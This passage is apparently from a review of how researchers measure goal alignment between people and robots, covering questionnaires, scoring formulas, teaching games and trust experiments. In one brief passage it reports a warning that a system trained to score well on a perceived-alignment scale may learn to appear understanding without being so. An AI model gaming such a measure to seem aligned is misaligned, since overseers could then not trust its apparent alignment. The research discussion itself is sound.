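If the best route is worth 20 to the robot and the person demonstrates one worth 15, the score is 15/20, or 0.75. The formula fails when all rewards are negative, as they are in the search task. If the best possible mission scores −10 and the demonstrated one −15, the result is 1.5, which is higher than the 1 a perfect demonstration would get. Wilde and Alonso-Mora therefore invert the ratio for negative rewards, which gives 10/15, or 0.67.

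One component can be high while the other is low, as with the partners whose health weights are 0.1 and 0.45 but who never disagree about the vehicle. A combined score would not show which component was low. A robot with the wrong weights needs to learn more about the person, while one with the right weights that still behaves badly may need better planning.

### Alignment over a whole mission

All these measures describe alignment at one point or over a set of decisions. To track alignment through a task, researchers have to repeat the measurement and summarise the results, and the choice of summary can change which robot scores best.

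Two hypothetical missions each cover 40 buildings. After every fourth building, a researcher calculates an alignment score as 1 minus the difference between the soldier's and the robot's health weights. In mission A, the soldier's goals stay the same and the robot gradually learns them. In mission B, the robot starts with a good estimate of the soldier's priorities, but those priorities change after building 20.

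| Buildings searched | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mission B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Suppose the researcher considers anything below 0.70 too low.

| Summary | Mission A | Mission B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
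| Final value | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Readings below 0.70 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Recovery time after a fall below 0.70 | no fall | 12 buildings |

Missions A and B have the same average and the same lowest score. The final value makes mission A look much better, but it does not reflect the robot's close alignment over 20 buildings in mission B. The time below the threshold shows how long the robot was poorly matched to the soldier, but not whether this was at the start, when a soldier might expect mistakes, or after a change that the robot was slow to detect. Recovery time measures that delay directly.

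The last two summaries depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.70, the robot in mission B never recovers. Researchers should choose the threshold before they see the results, ideally at the point where the gap starts to cause serious disagreements. They also need a rule for missions that end before the robot recovers, because leaving these out would make slow robots look faster than they are. If the soldier's goals change at building 38 and the robot hasn't caught up by building 40, its recovery time is more than two buildings.

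None of these summaries includes how dangerous each building is. Poor alignment at twelve buildings matters little if all twelve are obviously empty. Adding up the soldier's loss at every building would show how much the poor alignment matters, provided the researcher knows how the soldier's weights changed.

In *Forming Real-World Human-Robot Cooperation for Tasks with General Goal* (2020), Tao, Bowman and colleagues repeatedly measured how settled a goal was. Their 15 participants tilted a board with a robot to roll a ball to a safe position, starting with only a rough idea of where that was. In each round of training, the researchers added up the ball's distances from its average position. A falling total suggested that the goal was becoming more specific. However, the total would also be low if the robot held the ball still somewhere the person didn't like, so it doesn't measure how well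 the partners' goals match.

### What the search-task experiments measured

Although Bhat and colleagues define alignment as dynamic, they don't report how it changed during a mission in their experiments with people. Their companion paper reports trust, the number of agreements, willingness to rely on the robot, workload and performance. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, which covers their earlier pilot with 12 students, reports only trust and agreements. Agreement is the closest of these measures to alignment, but it includes any times when people agreed out of deference to the robot. The other measures are possible effects of alignment. In the simulation, the researchers knew the alignment gap exactly but reported only its effect on trust.

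The experiments therefore compare types of robot rather than degrees of alignment. This is a reasonable way to test whether adapting helps, but it doesn't show how closely or how quickly the adaptive robot matched each person.

The researchers recorded each participant's slider setting before the mission, and the robot updated its estimate of the health weight after every building. Plotting the gap between the two would show whether the estimate came close to the participant's setting after five buildings or 35, and whether trust rose before or after that. The slider's scale would still be a problem, and the setting would not reflect any later change of mind.

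The same data could be used to test more precisely whether alignment causes the adaptive robot's advantage. With an uninformed prior, all three robots started from a health weight of about 0.5. Participants whose own weight was also about 0.5 had little to gain from a robot that adapted. If they still trusted the adaptive robot much more than the other two, something other than closer goals must have been responsible.

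## How can people's own sense of alignment be measured?

Perceived alignment is how closely a person feels the robot's goals match their own. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire in which people rate how much they agree with statements about the robot. Their answers can differ from measures based on weights and choices because people see only what the robot does and have to guess its goals from that.

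People can misjudge a robot's intentions even when it is doing what they want. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person gathered the ingredients that went with it. When the robot's arm took an awkward, winding path in one condition, participants tended to think it was searching for something or trying to deceive them, although it was reaching for the right cup.

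People can also miss real improvements. In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), a robot handed over objects with better timing after the researchers tuned it to each participant. But the size of the improvement barely correlated with how smooth participants thought the handovers were.

Perceived alignment matters because people act on it. A soldier who thinks the robot considers only speed may ignore its advice, even if the robot gives health the same weight as the soldier does.

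### The Perceived Value Alignment Scale

Hegemann and colleagues developed the Perceived Value Alignment Scale because they found no validated questionnaire for measuring perceived value alignment. They define this as how closely a person thinks an artificial agent's values, goals and preferences match their own, after interacting with it and observing its behaviour.

The researchers began with 1,429 statements from existing questionnaires on related subjects, such as teamwork and shared understanding. They reworded these to fit any system and removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, which left 274. Seven experts then rated how relevant each one was, and the researchers kept 106.

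Next, about 600 people in the US and UK each watched or read one of six scenarios and rated all 106 statements. The scenarios included a self-driving car, a household robot, and a care robot that enforced health goals against its user's will. The researchers used factor analysis to select 15 statements that fell clearly into two groups. They dropped two of these after testing the scale on a separate sample of 259 people, leaving 13.

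Eight of the 13 items measure "value understanding", which is whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user. One is "[This system/agent] knows why I prefer a certain action." The other five measure "value manifestation", which is whether the system's actions and their results reflect what matters to the user. An example is "[This system/agent] led me away from what I wanted."

People answer each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The value manifestation items are all worded negatively, so researchers subtract each of those answers from 6. They then average the items in each group, and the overall score is the average of the two group averages. There are no typical scores yet, so a score of 3.8 means little unless it can be compared with another system's score or the same system's score at another time.

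The scale did well on standard statistical checks. Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently people answer items that should measure the same thing, was 0.89 for value understanding and 0.905 for value manifestation, out of a maximum of 1. The two-group model also fitted the second sample well, with a comparative fit index of 0.969 (researchers often look for at least 0.90). Trust correlated with value understanding at about 0.60 and with value manifestation at about 0.64, so people who felt that a system was aligned with them tended to trust it, but the two ratings were not interchangeable.

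Hegemann and colleagues also checked whether the scale could distinguish more aligned systems from less aligned ones, using answers from 658 people. Some watched a self-driving car turn left across traffic, either carefully or riskily. Others read about a travel assistant that had to plan a budget trip to London. One version planned the trip correctly, while the other chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The table shows how much higher the more aligned system scored, in standard deviations.

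| | Value understanding | Value manifestation |
|---|---|---|
| Careful car compared with risky car | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Right London compared with wrong London | 0.45 | 0.96 |

A six-item version of the scale has three items from each group, and its overall scores correlated at 0.96 with those of the full scale. It was slightly less sensitive, since the two cars' value understanding scores no longer differed significantly. Hegemann and colleagues tested the short version on the same data they had used to choose its items, so it still needs an independent test.

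### Would the scale work in a shared task?

The definition refers to people who have interacted with a system, but the participants only watched or read about one. A soldier who loses health after following bad advice might judge the robot more harshly than someone watching a video of the mission. *MAD-TN* (2019) raises a similar concern about measures of fluency, or how well the human and robot time their actions together. Guy Hoffman validated these measures with people who watched a simulated team, but someone working beside an idle robot may mind the idleness more.

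The scale may also partly measure competence. An assistant that makes a booking for the wrong London has made a factual mistake, whatever its priorities. The risky car might give too little weight to safety, or it might be bad at judging gaps in traffic. Value manifestation correlated more strongly with reliability and competence (0.67) than with any other trust rating. A clearer test would compare two equally capable robots with different goal weights.

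Other items are about how human the system seems. A soldier would probably disagree that a search robot "understands things as a human would" or that the two "have similar identities", even if the robot had the right health weight. The short version omits both items, so it may suit robots better. But it keeps "[This system/agent] understands the world around us", which is more about knowledge than goals.

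The wording of the items could also have helped produce the two groups. All eight value understanding items are worded positively and all five value manifestation items negatively, and some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Wording is unlikely to explain the groups fully, because the difference between the two cars was more than three times as large for value manifestation as for value understanding.

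### Goal questions in other questionnaires

Many researchers who study human-robot teams use Hoffman's fluency questionnaire. The version in the HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* has eight items, none of them about whether the partners' goals match. The closest item is about whether the robot "was committed to the success of the team", but a robot can be committed to finishing a mission and still put speed ahead of a soldier's safety. The database's reviewers found that the questionnaire met only 6 of 13 guidelines for developing a scale.

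Some researchers add questions about goals from the Working Alliance Inventory, which psychologists developed for counselling. *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (2020) drew on both questionnaires in its survey of 12 operators.

Researchers often combine the answers to these questions with answers about other topics. In *Enhancing team performance with transfer-learning during real-world human-robot collaboration* (2022), "The robot perceives accurately my goals" is part of a score that also covers trust and confidence in the robot's ability. *Supportive Actions for Manipulation in Human-Robot Coworker Teams* (2020) includes a similar item in a score for the robot's proficiency as a coworker, along with an item on whether it picked up the correct object. *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories*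 (2022) asks about "mutually agreed upon goals" under the heading of predictability. Researchers would need to report the goal items separately for such studies to show perceived alignment.

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two newer questionnaires and tested them with 409 people across three studies. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 items about how well an agent cooperates during a task, including whether it "knew enough of my goals to collaborate with me". The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items about whether the partners feel like a team.

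A soldier could agree with many of these statements about goals without having the same goals as the robot.

| Statement | The soldier could agree even if |
|---|---|
| "The robot perceives accurately my goals" | the robot knows the soldier's health weight but acts on its own |
| "The robot and I are working towards mutually agreed upon goals" | both want safety and speed but weight them differently |
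| "The agent made clear what it wanted to achieve" | the soldier wants something else |
| "The agent put aside its goals in favor of me" | the robot's goals are different and it is giving way |

The last statement also has the opposite problem. If the robot's goals already match the soldier's, the soldier might disagree with the statement because the robot has nothing to put aside.

Attig and colleagues found that people can give different ratings of how well they and a partner worked towards a goal, even when the goal stays the same. In one study, 94 students played Hanabi, a card game in which partners give each other hints and try to score as many points as possible together. Each student played with another person, with a program based on human strategies, and with a program that had learned its own strategy. All the partners had the same goal, but when students rated whether they and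 their partner had "worked together towards a goal", on a scale from 1 to 6, the averages were 4.9 for the person, 4.5 for the program based on human strategies and 2.9 for the program that had learned its own. That last program's moves were harder to interpret, and students seem to have taken this as a sign that it wasn't working with them.

The questionnaires may still reflect differences in goals when people can see those differences. Attig, Winzer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding successful human–AI teaming*, asked 182 people to correct factual errors in short articles with the help of different chatbots. One chatbot corrected the errors and added sources. Another corrected them but also simplified the text, which conflicted with the user's goal. Both did more than the task required, but participants liked the extra work only when it served their goal.

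### When perceived and actual alignment differ

A rating can be misleading. In a hypothetical example, two robots advise a soldier who has a health weight of 0.8 and wants the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above 25%.

Robot A also has a health weight of 0.8. It recommends the vehicle at a dangerous building, but it hasn't detected a fault in the door. The door jams, and the soldier loses two minutes and gets shot while climbing out.

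Robot B has a health weight of 0.6, so it recommends the vehicle only when the chance of a threat is above 67%. So far, every scan has shown either a 10% or a 90% chance of a threat. The soldier and robot B have therefore agreed every time.

The soldier might answer the six-item version of the Perceived Value Alignment Scale like this.

| Item | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a different outcome than I do | 1 | 1 |
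| I reject its preferred action | 4 | 1 |
| Led me away from what I wanted | 5 | 1 |
| Understands how its actions affect me | 3 | 4 |
| Understands the world around us | 2 | 4 |
| Knows why I prefer a certain action | 4 | 4 |
| **Value manifestation** (after reversing) | 2.67 | 5 |
| **Value understanding** | 3 | 4 |
| **Overall score** | 2.83 | 4.5 |

Robot B scores much higher, although robot A has the soldier's goals. If the next street has several buildings, each with a 50% chance of a threat, robot B will recommend entering all of them unprotected.

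For robot A, the answer to the first item is a better guide than the overall score, because the soldier realises that the robot was aiming for the same outcome. Researchers could also ask about goals and failures separately. In *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018), participants watched robots fail at tasks, then said what each robot had been trying to do and why it couldn't. The soldier could similarly say what balance of safety and speed robot A was aiming for, and whether the problem was its priorities, its information or the vehicle.

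Hegemann and colleagues suggest that high value understanding with low value manifestation could mean that a system understands the user but cannot act accordingly. But a capable robot that knows the soldier's goals and pursues different ones could produce the same pattern. A question about the cause of the problem would help distinguish the two.

To reveal the problem with robot B, the researchers would have to show the soldier what the robot would recommend at a building with a 50% chance of a threat, then ask for a new rating. More questions about past events won't reveal the problem, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

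A robot could also learn to seem aligned. Hegemann and colleagues warn that a system trained to score highly on their scale may learn to appear understanding without being so. They recommend also measuring behaviour in ways that do not depend on the user's impression.

### Repeated ratings during a task

A single rating at the end of a mission cannot show how perceived alignment changed. If a robot gives well-matched advice for 20 buildings and poorly matched advice for the next 20, the soldier might give it a middling rating or remember only the second half. Attig and colleagues recommend giving their questionnaires after each episode because people may blend episodes together when they look back.

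Repeating a long questionnaire would take too much time. At five seconds per item, answering six items after each of 40 buildings would take 20 minutes of the 25-minute search mission. A single slider after every fourth building would take 50 seconds in total. Participants in the search task already rate their trust after every building, so they could easily answer one more question, such as "How closely does the robot's balance between safety and speed match yours?"

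Other experiments have combined short, repeated questions with a longer survey. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), participants were asked after every nine trials which robot they preferred, and they completed the full survey at the end. Participants in *Enhancing team performance with transfer-learning during real-world human-robot collaboration* rated their control over the robot three times during the game but answered the questions about goals only at the end.

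Even a short question can affect the work. If the mission clock keeps running, answering takes up time that the soldier is trying to save. Stopping the clock avoids this but gives the soldier a rest that a real mission wouldn't allow. A question about the robot's priorities may also make the soldier watch for differences they would otherwise have ignored. To measure these effects, researchers could ask the questions in only half of the missions and compare the soldiers' choices. Researchers can easily ask a soldier questions between buildings, but a person carrying a heavy panel with a robot may have no safe moment to answer.

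Researchers can avoid interrupting a task by asking participants about the whole of it afterwards. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), for example, participants estimate what percentage of the time the robot was dependable. A similar question about how often the person and robot had the same priorities would take only a few seconds, but an answer of 50% wouldn't show whether their priorities differed early or late in the task.

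Repeated ratings are most useful alongside an estimate of the gap between the partners' goal weights. If ratings fall while the gap stays small, the soldier may be reacting to a fault or a run of bad luck. If the gap grows while ratings stay high, the soldier may not yet have reached a building where the difference matters.

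## Does the human also need to know the robot's goals?

A person can get good help from a robot without knowing its goals if the robot has already estimated the person's goals correctly and acts on that estimate. The person needs to know more while the robot is still learning, because they have to decide what to teach it and when to stop. Knowing the robot's goals also helps a person decide whether to follow its advice.

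A team can have any of these without the others:

- The robot's estimate of the person's goals is accurate.
- The person's picture of the robot's goals is accurate.
- Each partner knows that the other has an accurate picture.

Yuan and colleagues, who designed the game with three robot scouts, call alignment "bidirectional" when the robot's estimate of the person's goals and the person's understanding of the robot's goals both become accurate.

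### An accurate robot and a mistaken soldier

Suppose the robot in the search task has worked out that a soldier's health weight is 0.8 and acts on it. At a building with a 20% chance of a threat, it recommends going in without the vehicle. This is the right advice for the soldier, whose threshold is 25%, but a gunman inside shoots them. The soldier concludes that the robot puts speed first.

The next scan shows a 10% chance of a threat. The soldier would normally walk in, but uses the vehicle to teach the robot to be more careful. Only someone with a health weight above 0.91 would prefer the vehicle there, so a robot that assumes the choice reflects the soldier's actual preference raises its estimate of the soldier's health weight, making an accurate estimate worse.

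Now suppose the soldier knows that the robot's estimate is right, and the robot knows that the soldier knows. The soldier then has no reason to teach the robot anything, so if they still use the vehicle at a building rated at 10%, the robot should suspect that they have heard gunfire or changed their priorities.

People can also think a robot is learning when it isn't. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, examined 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robot learned nothing from the interaction, but its scripted movements, gaze and quick responses made it seem to be learning. Participants exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to help the robot, but this had no effect on what it did later.

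### A game in which only the human knows the goal

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a two-player game for a human and a robot. The human is a player who can choose to teach, whereas an earlier model by Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the robot's environment. Only the human knows the reward function, while the robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions. Both players receive the same reward, calculated from the human's function. The human gains by teaching, even though the game has no separate reward for teaching or learning, because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both players.

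The office-supplies example, in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, shows how teaching can pay. If the human makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 more. If the human makes one of each, the robot takes this to mean that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each. The total rewards are:

two paperclips: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ

one of each: 1 + 50 = 51

The human should therefore make two paperclips only when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.55, and two staples only when θ is below about 0.45. Someone working alone would make one of each only if the items were worth exactly the same. When θ is 0.52, making one of each raises the team's total from 47.84 to 51.

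Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human steering a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. When the human acted as though alone, they went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. When teaching the robot, the human visited other good areas too. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot learned more on all three measures when the human taught it.

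To teach well, the human needs to know what the robot currently believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human and robot can reach the best possible result with strategies that depend only on the current situation and the robot's belief about the reward. But Sanneman and Shah point out that keeping track of what the robot believes may be too hard for people in some tasks, and suggest that the robot should show them what it has learned.

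The number of possible goals makes the game hard to solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier work on these games, now called "assistance games", considered about ten possible reward functions or fewer. Its own test environment has about 10^400.

### Teaching on purpose

Reasoning about a partner's beliefs could go on forever, because the robot has a belief about the human's goal, the human has a belief about that belief, the robot has a belief about the human's belief, and so on. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, avoid this by looking for two strategies that fit each other. The "pedagogic" human considers what each action will teach the robot, and the "pragmatic" robot interprets each action as coming from someone who is teaching. A "literal" robot instead interprets actions as though the human were ignoring the robot.

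In their example, a person wants to make soup, but the robot thinks they want a salad. Both recipes need tomatoes and bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn, the person waits. The literal robot does not infer that the person wants soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted a salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

Fisac and colleagues then simulated a kitchen with four recipes and people who varied in how reliably they chose. The table shows how often each team made the right meal.

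| Rationality coefficient | Literal robot, person not teaching | Pragmatic robot, person teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (erratic) | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These simulated people knew the robot's belief and reasoned exactly as the pragmatic robot expected. Real partners may not settle on the same code. For example, if a person can press a blue or red button to request a blue or red object, most people would expect the colours to match, but the reverse pairing works just as well if both partners use it.

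### When the person isn't teaching

A pragmatic robot can badly misread someone who isn't trying to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement and watches someone walk to learn whether it may also cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone who isn't thinking about the robot takes each route equally often, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that assumes it is being taught would therefore wrongly conclude that the grass is off limits when it sees the first person take the pavement.

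Suppose the robot starts with a 50% belief that the grass is fine, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot lowers that belief to 33%. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, although the person may have taken the pavement by chance.

Milli and Dragan prove that when both partners share the same reward, a pragmatic robot with a person who isn't teaching never does better than a literal robot with a person who is. They also tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people. Even when people had been trying to teach, the pragmatic robot was no better than the literal one at working out the reward function. They suggest that people vary in how much they teach, and that this variation hurts the pragmatic robot more.

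Lazarski and Fisac (2026) respond in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks. Two are already stacked, and the person will add one before the robot adds the last. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose a person wants shape A, but the robot thinks the chance of that is only 20%. The person places their block at the side, since a block on top would rule out shape A. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted shape B would start at the side half the time. It raises its estimate for A to only 33% and puts its own block on top, which makes shape B. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have started on top to avoid confusion, so it completes shape A.

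The same example also illustrates Milli and Dragan's concern. If 20% of people really do want shape A and the rest want B, the robots build the right shape this often:

| | Person teaches | Person doesn't teach |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |

The literal robot gets 80% by building shape B for everyone. The pragmatic robot lets people have either shape, but only if they know how it will interpret their first block. A person who wants B but happens to start at the side will get A. Lazarski and Fisac argue that the extra control is worth having even when the robot's model of the person is inaccurate. That argument is much stronger if the robot tells people its rule in advance, for example "If you want shape A, start at the side".

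### The Scout Exploration Game

Yuan and colleagues measured alignment in both directions in their Scout Exploration Game. Each human commander received one of seven sets of weights for four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting resources. Four sets had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except collecting resources. The three scouts began with a weight of 0.25 on each goal.

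When the robot scouts asked the commander to accept or reject their routes, they always proposed the plan they currently considered best, so that the commander could see what they were aiming for. They did this even when they could have learned more from a different question.

The scouts interpreted the commander's answers literally, assuming that a commander accepts routes that serve the important goals. They also interpreted them pragmatically, assuming that the commander chooses the combination of answers that will bring the scouts' weights closest to the right ones. The pragmatic interpretation works only if the commander has some idea of the scouts' current weights.

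The researchers analysed data from 135 students in three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals. Another saw a brief explanation of each route's main benefit, such as saving time. The third also saw a full explanation that covered the costs, such as less exploration, and how the scouts' weights were changing.

Every two rounds, the commanders used sliders to show how they thought the scouts weighted the four goals. The researchers compared these answers with the scouts' actual weights, and the scouts' weights with the commanders' assigned weights, at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the game. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of weights rank the goals.

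| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the scouts' estimate and the commander's weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Commanders' picture of the scouts' weights | Did not improve | Improved | Improved most |
| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

Leaving ties aside, the three correlations mean that the scouts put about 3.6, 4.2 and 4.5 of the six pairs of goals in the right order, while guessing would get three right on average. The scouts in all three groups learned something, but even the best estimates were rough. The groups already differed a quarter of the way through the game. The small gap between brief and full explanations was not statistically significant.

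The commanders learned about the scouts more slowly. From the halfway point on, commanders who received full explanations understood the scouts' weights more accurately than either other group. Those who received brief explanations did clearly better than those who saw only proposals, but not until the end. Commanders who saw only proposals understood the scouts' weights no better after about 15 rounds than at the start, so watching a robot's choices may not be enough to reveal its goals.

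These results are less certain for two reasons. The full explanations described the scouts' changing weights, so commanders in that group could partly read the answer off the screen. The researchers also removed 13 people with unusually high or low alignment scores, which could have affected the differences between groups.

Explanations made no difference to trust. Every five rounds, commanders rated their confidence in the scouts and how likely the scouts were to cause harm, and the three groups gave similar ratings. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is partly because the scouts were unlikely to make catastrophic mistakes and were guaranteed to reach their destination. They left the effect of alignment on task performance to later work.

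### Why better understanding didn't help the scouts

Commanders with full explanations understood the scouts better than those with brief ones, but the scouts learned about equally well from both groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest that commanders may have been too busy with the map and three sets of messages to use the extra detail. Alternatively, the detail may have been useless because commanders could only accept or reject each route, which allowed just eight combinations of answers per round.

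Suppose a commander gives resources a weight of 0.1, and a scout proposes a detour to collect gold. A brief explanation shows that the detour is for resources, so the commander rejects it. A full explanation might also show that the scouts' weight for resources has risen to 0.4. The commander now knows how large the error is but has no way to tell the scouts, and rejects the detour as before.

Researchers could test these explanations by letting some commanders correct the scouts' weights directly. If the limited answers were the problem, full explanations should then help the scouts learn faster. If commanders were overloaded, a simpler map or fewer messages should help more.

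### How a robot can explain its goals

Sanneman and Shah distinguish explanations that describe a robot's goals and weights from those that show the resulting behaviour. A robot can describe its goals by listing all its weights, listing only the most important ones, or combining several into a broader idea such as "safety". It can show its behaviour by demonstrating its best and worst routes, or what it would do in situations where a wrong choice would have serious consequences. Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions of goals to work better in simple tasks and examples of behaviour to work better in complex ones, and proposed an experiment to test this.

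In the search task, a robot could tell the soldier "My health weight is 0.6" or "I recommend the vehicle when the chance of a threat is above 67%". The soldier can compare the threshold with their own choices without knowing the robot's penalties for injuries and delays. But if those penalties changed, the soldier would need the weight or a new threshold.

### A robot that explains what it hasn't learned

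A robot that is still learning can also explain where its knowledge is weak. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026), Merker and colleagues describe a coffee-carrying arm that compares a person's demonstrations with those of simulated people who either pursued or ignored each goal. The arm uses this comparison to judge how much variation in the person's demonstrations is too much. It then picks the set of neglected goals that best explains the pattern and names those goals to the person.

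The robot treats the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about the goal it named, and the old ones mainly as evidence about the other goals. It can do this because it told the person to focus on the named goal and can reasonably assume that they did.

In the user study, 12 people each taught the robot under three conditions: it asked for demonstrations without giving a reason, first showed the movement it currently rated best, or named the goal it was unsure about. On average, naming the goal led to a better reward function than giving no reason, but showing the movement did not. After seeing the movement, people often misjudged which goal the robot was missing.

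Most of the benefit came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When the researchers weighted the old and new ones equally, the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the reward function worse by 0.017 instead of better by 0.021. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. But the explanation is what justifies that weighting, because a robot has no good reason to assume that the person was concentrating on the neglected goal unless it knows that the person received an explanation.

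Naming a goal can still leave people unsure what the robot needs. When the robot mentioned the distance to the laptop, some participants showed it a safe working distance and others moved the cup as far away as they could. Participants also became less consistent about the goals the robot had not mentioned. A more specific explanation might give the robot's current estimate, such as "I keep the cup 20 centimetres from the laptop. Is that enough?"

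Explanations did not significantly reduce the participants' workload. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred to see the robot's movement, and two preferred no guidance. Those who preferred seeing the movement often said it gave them something concrete to correct.

Workload did fall in the October 2026 follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, where people chose between two movements instead of guiding the arm by hand. Merker and colleagues found that naming the neglected goal made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. Naming it did not significantly improve participants' sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn. Some participants wanted to balance all the goals themselves.

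## Does closer alignment improve trust, performance and smooth teamwork?

In the search task, students trusted a robot far more when it adopted their goal weights than when it kept its own poorly matched ones, but their missions did not go clearly better. Adapting made almost no difference when the robots already had a good estimate of what people wanted. There is much less evidence about smooth teamwork, because researchers have mostly studied it in partners who already share a goal.

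### The two search-task experiments

Bhat and colleagues compared the adaptive robot with the non-learner and the non-adaptive learner, which both kept their own weights.

With the informed prior, the three robots had very similar results.

| Informed prior, 30 students | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
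| Agreements (out of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Performance (by the student's own weights) | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

The only statistically significant difference was that students intended to rely less on the adaptive robot than on the non-learner. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive robot's small adjustments made it harder to predict. The result could also be due to chance, because they compared the robots on seven measures, and seven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 30% of the time. But the adaptive robot also had the lowest performance score and the highest workload, so it may really have been slightly worse. A robot that starts with a good estimate and then learns from a student's hasty choices can end up with a worse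 estimate.

With the uninformed prior, the adaptive robot did much better than the other two.

| Uninformed prior, 24 students | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Agreements (out of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
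| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

All the differences between robots were significant except the one in performance. Students also felt less frustrated with the adaptive robot and thought they had performed better with it. Trust in the adaptive robot held steady, but trust in the other two was lower after the last site than on average over the mission, so it probably fell during the mission. Even so, students' intention to rely on the adaptive robot was below the midpoint of the scale.

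These results appear in more than one publication. The human experiment in Bhat and colleagues' *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* is the uninformed-prior experiment, with the same 24 students. The 12 students in the earlier pilot may be among them, since the pilot had the same design and the researchers were still collecting data when they reported it. All this evidence comes from about 54 students at one university.

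In the simulation, misalignment reduced trust mainly when threats were common, so the adaptive robot's advantage might also be smaller in a safer town.

### Learning someone's goals without acting on them

Students trusted the non-adaptive learner, which learned their weights without adopting them, hardly more than the robot that learned nothing. This helps explain where the extra trust came from, because in this task a robot gained little by learning a person's goals unless it also acted on them.

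But students could judge the robots only by their advice. If the non-adaptive learner had told them, "I know you would rather be safe, but I am giving more weight to time", they might have trusted it more, or at least known when to ignore it.

### Were the other robots a weak comparison?

With the uninformed prior, the two robots that didn't adapt had a fixed health weight of about 0.5. Bhat and colleagues expected most people to care more about health than time, so these robots were a poor match for most participants from the start. With the informed prior, all three robots started with weights that favoured health.

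Whether a weight of 0.5 is neutral depends on the penalties it multiplies. In the experiment, an injury removed 5 points of health and using the vehicle took about 1% of the mission time. If full health is 100 points, a student who gives equal weight to a percentage of health and a percentage of mission time should use the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above 20%. The simulation set equal penalties for an injury and for using the vehicle, so a robot with a weight of 0.5 would never recommend it.

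The fixed robots probably recommended the vehicle at least sometimes. If students used it at roughly the 23 sites with threats, they would have agreed with a robot that never recommended it at only about 17 sites, but they agreed with the fixed robots at about 28. The students may instead have taken more risks than expected. Bhat and colleagues give the costs for the simulation but not for the experiment, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Either way, students rejected the fixed robots' advice about 12 times per mission and the adaptive robot's only four or five times.

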